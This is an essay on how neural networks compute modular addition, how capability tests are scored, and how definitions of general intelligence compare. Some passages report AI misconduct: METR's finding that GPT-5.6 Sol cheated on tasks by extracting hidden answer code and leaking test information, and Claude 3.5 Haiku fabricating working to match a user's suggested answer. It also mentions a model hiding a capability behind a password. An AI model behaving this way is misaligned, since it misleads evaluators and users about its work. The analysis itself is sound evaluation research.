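*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, describes two methods of adding numbers that both start by placing them on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The clock method adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which is inside the circle at 210 degrees, and doubles that angle to get 420 degrees again. The clock method has to multiply values from the two inputs, while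 the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary network units can easily compute.

The two methods don't quite behave the same. If the numbers are opposite each other, such as 3 and 9, the halfway point is the centre of the circle, which gives no direction. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, set out the formula for the score that the pizza method gives to each possible answer. It includes the factor

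|cos(k(a − b)/2)|,

where a and b are the numbers and k is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30 degrees. This factor is 1 when the numbers are equal, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 3 and 9. The clock method has no such factor. A network can still get the right answer by combining several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. So the two methods can behave alike if we record only the answers, but not if we record the scores as well.

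Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers with ordinary, trainable attention learned the clock method, and that those with fixed, uniform attention learned the pizza method. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded a published example of each network and examined the values that reach the first layer of units after the attention step. In both networks, the values for all pairs of numbers formed a flat disc, as expected under the pizza method. The supposed clock network also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to identify pizza networks. The researchers conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

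They did find a different structure in a network that places the representations of the two numbers side by side instead of adding them. Its values formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which each number has its own angle. Unlike the disc, the torus records which number came first. That information is useless for addition, but the networks still differ in what they store.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a description that covers all these networks, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. Similarly, each circle in a network favours a set of possible answers, and the right answer is the one that all the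 circles favour. As the modulus n grows, the number of circles needed grows only with log n, and the networks the researchers trained followed this pattern closely.

On this view, the clock and pizza methods are like two versions of one search program that store their data differently. The description still excludes some networks, such as one that simply memorised the answers. But the two papers come from largely the same group, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

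The task itself may explain why networks converge. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that if a network learns that the order and grouping of numbers don't affect their sum, its representations of the numbers will form a closed helix. However, the proof assumes that the numbers lie along a continuous loop, so it explains the loop's shape more than why the loop forms.

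### How language models add

Language models also seem to use circles for ordinary addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which correctly added between 77 and 98 per cent of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number by its position on a helix, which combines a line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

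To test whether the models use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to the internal values for a number and inserted the fitted values into a run with a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the matching answer's score 86 per cent as much as inserting the original values. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers together. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

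Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one. The pizza method also ends with the sum on a circle, so finding the sum there doesn't show which method the model used. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say the models may use several methods at once.

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than a definite algorithm. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), seems to fit this view better. According to a reader's review of the study, one feature, or internal pattern of activity, appears when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. This feature works like one cell of the ten-by-ten grid in Levesque's Book B, whose reader looks up pairs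 of digits but is still adding.

The two accounts could therefore describe the same process at different levels, with many small look-ups carrying out an operation on the circle of 10. They would predict different errors if some look-ups were missing. A model without the look-up for 6 and 9 might fail only on those sums, which would be surprising if it applied one rule to all digits.

### Which differences count?

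*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a way to tell whether two models work alike without first working out how either works. Under its definition, two explanations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

To apply this idea, they change parts of each model that play no role in the task, which produces variants that should work the same way. They then check whether a model's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The two models score close to 1 if the variant is closer only about half the time, since the comparison then can't separate them, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

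Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each program, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Variants of the same program had high scores when compared with each other. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The method can therefore detect when similarly accurate networks use different algorithms, and also degrees of difference between them.

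They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent. This suggests that models of very different sizes can share a method, while models from different families may use different methods for the same task.

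Whether two networks work alike inside depends on what we count as similar. Sun and Toneva treat two sets of internal values as alike if a linear transformation can turn each into the other. By that standard, the network with weights 2 and 2 is the same inside as the one with weights 8 and 0.5, and so are all the linear networks we can make by inserting Q and its inverse. Braun and colleagues compare how similar the internal values are for different inputs, and these similarities generally change unless Q is a rotation or reflection. Q can also spread information over more units, which would increase the circuit size that He and colleagues measure.

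We have to choose a level of description. Sun and Toneva found that definitions of equivalence that don't specify one lead to absurd results. If we describe parity networks only by their answers, all correct ones are alike by definition, but if we describe every weight, even swapping two units makes a network different.

The right level of description depends on what we want to predict. If two networks both store the parity so far and update it correctly with each new digit, they will give the same answers for longer strings, whether two units or four hold the parity. To predict the effect of deleting a unit, we have to know which units hold the parity.

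Anthropic's study, published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a difference that matters for new inputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its working for two calculations. In the first, the researchers could trace a real calculation of the square root of 0.64. The second asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave 0.8 as the cosine. Both answers looked like honest working. But when the researchers changed the suggested answers, the working for the cosine changed to match, while the model still found the correct square root.

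## What can a finite set of tests show about a capability?

Tracing a calculation inside a model, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, takes a lot of work. Evaluators usually give a model a set of questions and count the right answers.

Suppose a system answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake. If it fails on a share p of all the questions in the pool, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 when p is 1 per cent. A system that fails at least 1 per cent of the time would therefore have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence level is about 3/n, so lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

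The limit holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. The parity machine with a secret code would almost certainly pass 300 random tests, and its failure rate on random strings is below 1 per cent, but anyone who knows the code can make it fail every time.

This matters even when nobody is looking for failures. Suppose a system always gets one kind of question wrong, and that kind makes up 0.5 per cent of the pool. The system still has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests, because the sample may not include any questions of that kind. A customer who asks only those questions will never get a right answer.

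The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. Each puzzle in François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, gives a few examples of a coloured grid and its transformed version. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC groups simpler puzzles of this kind by concept, such as "inside and outside". Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model solved 63.5 per cent of the grids on average, but no model solved all ten grids for as many as 24 per cent of the puzzles.

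If a model had an independent 63.5 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten for only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. If it always solved either all ten or none, it would solve all ten for 63.5 per cent. The best models were between these extremes, so the 16,000 grids provide less information than 16,000 unrelated puzzles would. The original ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle. Three right answers on a puzzle rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent, and ten rule out those above 26 per cent.

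Some recent definitions of capability suit this kind of measurement. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if the model's chance of success with limited computation reaches a chosen threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer.

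Both definitions are behavioural. The threshold is meant to exclude lucky guesses and ensure that the model has the internal features it needs to solve the task. It excludes most lucky guesses, but a table of stored answers would pass with a success rate of 100 per cent without having those features.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Someone who knows how to add may get a sum wrong when tired, and a student who has memorised the answers may get every sum right without knowing how to add.

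In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) argue that most AI studies report performance and assume that it is a good guide to competence. Their own tests include a minor example of how the two can differ. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2 per cent on ConceptARC when they required grids in a particular format, but 72.5 per cent when they also accepted other ways of writing the same grid.

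In one of its two possible senses, competence is a disposition to give right answers to all the relevant questions under good conditions, including questions that nobody asks. This behavioural definition makes competence like the fragility of a vase. According to *The Material Mind*, philosophers disagree about whether a vase's fragility corresponds to a real property that helps cause it to break, and they disagree about intelligence for the same reasons.

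Competence could also mean having a method, such as counting, which lets us say a person can tell the parity of a string of any length. Beger and colleagues come close to this meaning when they ask whether a system relies on generalisable mechanisms or narrower patterns.

### Would the model succeed if it tried?

A capable system can fail because it isn't trying. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, therefore propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They borrow this conditional account from philosophical work on human abilities and put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents.

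To test for a capability, they say, we have to choose a set of questions and decide what counts as success. They give the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. We could show him vases and check his verdicts, or ask him to list the features that distinguish a real one. His results on Yuan vases would be good evidence only if Yuan and Ming vases are similar enough.

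Success usually depends on a model's outputs, but Harding and Sharadin allow it to depend on internal states too, such as whether the model represents a certain property of the question. Their account can therefore produce either behavioural or structural definitions. Even if we judge success by outputs alone, we still have to define what it means for a model to try.

Suppose one program computes the parity of a string, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the right or the wrong answer. A second program tosses a coin to choose "odd" or "even" without reading the string. Both answer "odd" half the time for every string, so no number of questions could tell them apart. Yet the first would succeed if it stopped tossing the coin, while the second has no other way to choose an answer. If trying means answering without the coin toss, then defining capability as what a system would succeed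 at if it tried is structural, because the definition applies to only one of two programs with the same behaviour.

(A program that always gave the wrong parity would be easier to catch. It would have to know the right answer, or something equivalent, to avoid it 300 times in a row.)

But if the first program stops tossing the coin whenever someone types a password, the two programs differ in behaviour, even if nobody ever types the password. This suggests a behavioural version of the conditional account, in which a model has a capability if some instruction would make it succeed reliably.

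That version needs limits on the instruction. If we can choose a different instruction for each question, we can include the answer in it, and any model that can copy will succeed on every question. The same instruction must therefore work for all the questions. It must also be short, because a long one could contain a table of answers or a complete method like Levesque's Book B.

Even with these limits, a capability can be hard to rule out. If a model shows a capability only when the prompt contains a 100-digit password, an evaluator who doesn't know the password has almost no chance of guessing it. Failing to find an instruction that works is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

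Evaluators sometimes train a model a little on a task to see whether it can do it. "Would succeed after a little training" is not a behavioural criterion, even though we measure only outputs. The linear networks with weights 2 and 2, and 8 and 0.5, behave identically before training, but one small training step on the same example changes the second network's output about eight times as much, because the change is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

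In an old objection to conditional accounts of human ability, associated with Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm, someone has such a horror of blood that he can't bring himself to choose a red sweet. He would take one if he chose to, but it seems wrong to say that he can. A model trained to refuse certain requests is in a similar position if no instruction gets it to comply. Whether we say it "can" help with them depends on which changes we allow. He et al. stopped nearly all refusals in five models by changing the models' internal activity, which a user typing questions can't do.

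### Does it matter how the model got the answer?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a "time horizon". It gives a model software tasks that take people anywhere from minutes to many hours, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same set of attempts:

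| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods forbidden in the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

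METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so the two higher estimates depend heavily on extrapolation. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI shared with METR.

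A rule against cheating makes the score depend on how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't make the definition structural. METR can observe the commands the model runs and the files it opens. If we count these as outputs, two models that submit the same program can still differ in behaviour, like two sorting programs that return the same list but take different amounts of time.

It is harder to observe when a model is remembering an answer. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from public projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of the problems and their solutions had been in models' training data.

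To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

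The audit also found problems with the tests. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the problem description hadn't mentioned. The remaining faulty problems had other faults. In total, about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a solver with no inside knowledge could hardly score more than 84 per cent.

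Faulty tests lower a model's score and remembered solutions raise it, so different combinations of the two could produce the same score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were also broken.

A remembered fix repairs the software as well as a new one would. We discount it because we want to know how the model will do on problems it hasn't seen, and problems from its training data aren't a random sample of those. We can therefore explain what is wrong with the scores without mentioning what happens inside the model. With enough new problems, a purely behavioural test could separate a model that can fix software from one that only remembers fixes. OpenAI recommends using privately written problems for this reason.

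### What counts as part of the system?

We have to decide what belongs to a system before we can say what it does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that manages its context, tools and attempts during a test.

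With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. The best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
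|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with that harness and 38.3 per cent when it kept its reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

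The switching machine shows why memory matters. Suppose a test resets the machine to "even" after every digit. The machine can then report only whether the last digit was a one, which gives the right parity for about half of all strings. If the test doesn't reset it, the machine is always right. Its rules are the same in both tests, but the first test erases its record of the parity so far.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to show how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. Astra scored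 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the software that chooses a token from these scores. They consider this division largely a matter of convention, and suggest that anything evaluators keep the same in every test can count as part of the model. The harness varies here, so it would be a background condition, and "Astra can solve these games" is incomplete until we say which harness Astra uses.

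We also have to check how much the harness contributes to the score. A harness that contained the solution to every game would give a perfect score to any model that could copy. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, mainly preserves what the model has already worked out. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own programs, and attributed those results to the model and its tools together.

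### Marking the rule as well as the answer

Beger and colleagues tried to measure competence more directly by asking models for the rule they had found in each ConceptARC puzzle as well as the new grid. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 test grids. In the main version, the models received each grid as rows of numbers from 0 to 9, with each number standing for a colour. The researchers compared the models with people from an earlier study, who had seen the grids as pictures.

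They sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule used the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fitted all the examples without using that concept, and an incorrect rule didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. The colour numbers were only labels, and although the rule fitted the examples, it gave the wrong grid in the test.

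These are the results when the models saw numbers and could run programs:

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns give the share of correct grids that came with each kind of rule. o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The figure for people rises to 9 per cent if we leave out the rules that the researchers couldn't classify.

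When the models saw pictures instead, accuracy understated their ability to find the rules. o3 produced the right grid 29.2 per cent of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0 per cent of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

A stated rule is another output, so Beger and colleagues were observing more behaviour instead of looking inside the models. A model's account of its method can be false, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's working for a cosine showed. In their study, the rule matched the grid more than 90 per cent of the time, but a model could still have found the grid another way and then described it. The models were also inconsistent when the researchers ran 48 of the tests three times. Each model's rules fell into the same group all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases.

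People might use the same shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of pictures, and Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are questioning the inference from high scores to humanlike reasoning, which others had drawn from tests that used the same numbers. This is a fair answer, but the study still doesn't show that people would reason more abstractly than models if both had the same input.

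In a preliminary experiment, researchers replaced the ten numbers in the puzzle grids with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the intended rules unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77.2 to 63.2 per cent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 per cent in another. The model may have been using the order of the numbers, or it may just have been less used to reading grids made of symbols.

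More tests of the same kind won't always expose a shortcut. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule gave the right answer for the examples and would have worked for all the puzzle's other test grids. To expose the shortcut, someone would have to suspect it and design a stack in which the bottom shape filled more of its rectangle than the other shapes did of theirs.

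Mondorf and colleagues examined models' internal activity as well as their answers. They found similar activity for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the rules were quite different. The activity was less closely related to concepts such as "inside and outside". The models therefore had information about the operation, but only an experiment that changed this activity could establish whether they used that information to find the answer.

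## Do current definitions of general intelligence pick out the same systems?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is supposed to cover nearly all abilities, while a puzzle or a software task tests only one or a few. In 2026, researchers disagreed in public about whether AI systems already had it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can do almost any work that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 for a book about systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can learn to solve new problems. So even the earliest uses described both what a system does and what it is like inside.

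### Universal intelligence

In a 2007 paper, Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. AIXI, which weighs environments in a similar way, gets the highest possible score.

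The formula describes the agent only by its policy, so two systems with the same behaviour always get the same score, even if one needs a billion years to choose each action. It also has no threshold above which a system counts as generally intelligent. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a model, because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses a hypothetical score of this kind to define "progress" in AI.

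The weights also make the measure differ from what most people mean by intelligence. If a realistic office takes a million bits to simulate, it has a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), so doing well in that environment adds almost nothing to the score. A program that handled many simple environments but couldn't hold a conversation might outscore a person who can.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

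*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a more practical definition. It rates systems as "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" or "Superhuman", and separately as narrow or general. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a Competent one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that how models produce their outputs raises important scientific questions, but that she and her colleagues chose to judge what systems can do. They rated ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging AGI. Scientific American points out that the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must handle to count as general.

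Burnell and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, supply some of these details. They list ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of those adults that each system outperforms.

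Burnell and colleagues cite Marr's distinction and say that they are concerned with what a system accomplishes, not how. This applies even to those of their faculties that sound structural, such as metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to control them. A system that reliably reports when it is likely to be wrong would do well on metacognition, whatever produced the report. Burnell and colleagues also evaluate the whole system, including its tools and harness, and admit that this is a little like calling someone more intelligent for having a calculator.

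In their scheme, a system that scores below the human median in any faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. By this standard, most people would have them too. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in all of them. The real share is higher because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. But even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be only one in eleven.

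### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and grouping those on which the same people tend to do well. The abilities fall into ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

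| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

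Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is behavioural if we count response times as outputs. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that its weakest point is the equal weighting of its ten domains. A system that cannot retain new information can still score points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that we should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't call it that either, since full marks in the other nine domains would give it only 90 per cent. The objection works better against treating a score of 57 per cent as more than halfway to AGI.

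Reynolds also says that current models use long context windows or external retrieval to "fake" persistence. If a model writes notes at the end of one session, reads them at the start of the next, and can then recall a story from the day before, it has passed a behavioural test of long-term storage. We can call this fake only if we care where the memory is kept or expect a model that relies on notes to fail some further test.

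Scores on human tests may also mean something different for machines. A person who can recall a story the next day can usually learn a new routine too, so a short test of one ability helps predict the other. The same abilities may not go together in a language model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this an open question that the tests' long record with people can't settle.

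### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, proposed a definition in 2019 that counts what a system needs in order to become good at something. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. A simplified version of his formula averages this quantity over the tasks:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

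Priors are the information about the solution that the system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond the examples the system learned from. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Chollet's reason is that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data.

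Both learners had to find a hidden rule about strings of digits, and the one that solved equations needed far less experience to become as skilled as the one that filled in a table. But Chollet would also count it against the equation-solver that it knew in advance what kind of rule to look for.

Chollet's definition is structural because a system's score depends partly on its priors, and these depend on what the system contains. An observer can count the examples a system receives without looking inside it, but cannot determine its priors that way. Suppose two programs respond identically to every input, but one also has the answers in a file it never opens. That program has more priors and therefore a lower score. Like a limit on size, the definition does not specify how the system works.

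### Comparing a table, a model and a person

We can test whether these definitions agree by applying them to Block's lookup table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an adult human. Suppose the lookup table stores what one particular adult would do during any possible hour, and its inputs include pictures and sounds. The last row of the comparison adds the view that general intelligence requires a certain internal organisation.

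| Definition | What it looks at | Block's table | GPT-6 Astra | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Outputs | Same as the adult it copies, for an hour | Not settled | Not settled |
| *Levels of AGI* | Outputs | Same level as that adult | At least Emerging, otherwise not settled | Emerging or Competent, depending on the tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues | Outputs | Same profile as that adult | Not settled | Usually below the median somewhere |
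| Hendrycks and colleagues | Outputs and speed | Same score, except for memory beyond an hour | Not settled | Meant to be near 100%, but not settled |
| Chollet | Outputs relative to priors and experience | Depends on how we measure priors | Not settled | Not settled |
| Internal organisation | How the system works | No | Not settled | Yes, as the standard case |

The table matches the adult wherever only outputs count. Burnell and colleagues want tests to be unpublished and varied in format, which protects well against a system that has memorised some of the answers, but not against a table with an entry for every input. The time limit matters for tests of long-term memory, because a table that starts afresh each hour can't recall yesterday's story, though a larger table could.

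If a program could model the adult, Block's table would score about as well as that program under Chollet's definition, even though all the table's answers are in place before it starts. The definition counts priors against a system, but it measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, not by the space it takes up. A table of parities for all strings of twenty digits has about a million entries, but a short program can produce it by running the switching machine on every string and recording the results. By this measure, the parity table contains hardly more information than the machine. Likewise, Block's table would contain hardly more information than the program that modelled the adult. It also responds to examples as the adult would, because it has different entries for what the adult would say after seeing them. If we measured priors by storage instead,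 a table of 10^18,000 bits would score practically nothing.

GPT-6 Astra is surely at least Emerging, since DeepMind's researchers gave that rating to the chatbots of 2023. Whether it is Competent depends on tasks and human comparisons that the paper doesn't specify. Burnell and colleagues profile hypothetical systems and say that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still lacking. GPT-5 clearly fell short of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. To meet it, a later model would also have to store new information over the long term, and whether Astra can do so may depend on whether its notes count as part of the system.

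Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses, which is evidence of skill at unfamiliar games. To turn these results into a score on Chollet's definition, we would have to decide when learning begins. If it begins before training, the model has few priors and an enormous amount of experience. If it begins when the game starts, everything from training counts as priors. The same problem arises in scoring people, because an adult comes to a new game with years of schooling and whatever evolution has built in.

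The adult's results are the strangest, because people are supposed to be the standard. Most adults are skilled at only a few things, so their level depends on which tasks we choose. Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions include one on the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many people we would call generally intelligent could not answer both.

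Definitions based only on outputs can classify even existing systems differently. They compare machines with different groups of people (skilled adults, secondary-school graduates or the well educated) and include different abilities.

### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had scored GPT-5 at 57 per cent on their measure of general intelligence.

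The comment starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson's article for the university, Chen and his co-authors require breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, which no individual person has either, and they don't require a humanlike way of working or abilities beyond those of people.

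They consider three increasingly demanding kinds of evidence instead of a single test. Turing-test evidence includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. Expert evidence includes gold medals in olympiads and solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields. Superhuman evidence would be revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that the best models have met the first two standards, and that few people meet the third.

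They also defend judging by behaviour. They argue that because we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, we shouldn't demand this of machines. They answer the objection that language models lack a model of the world by arguing that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Block's table can also do that, as long as the question comes within the hour of conversation the table covers.

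### Disagreements about facts

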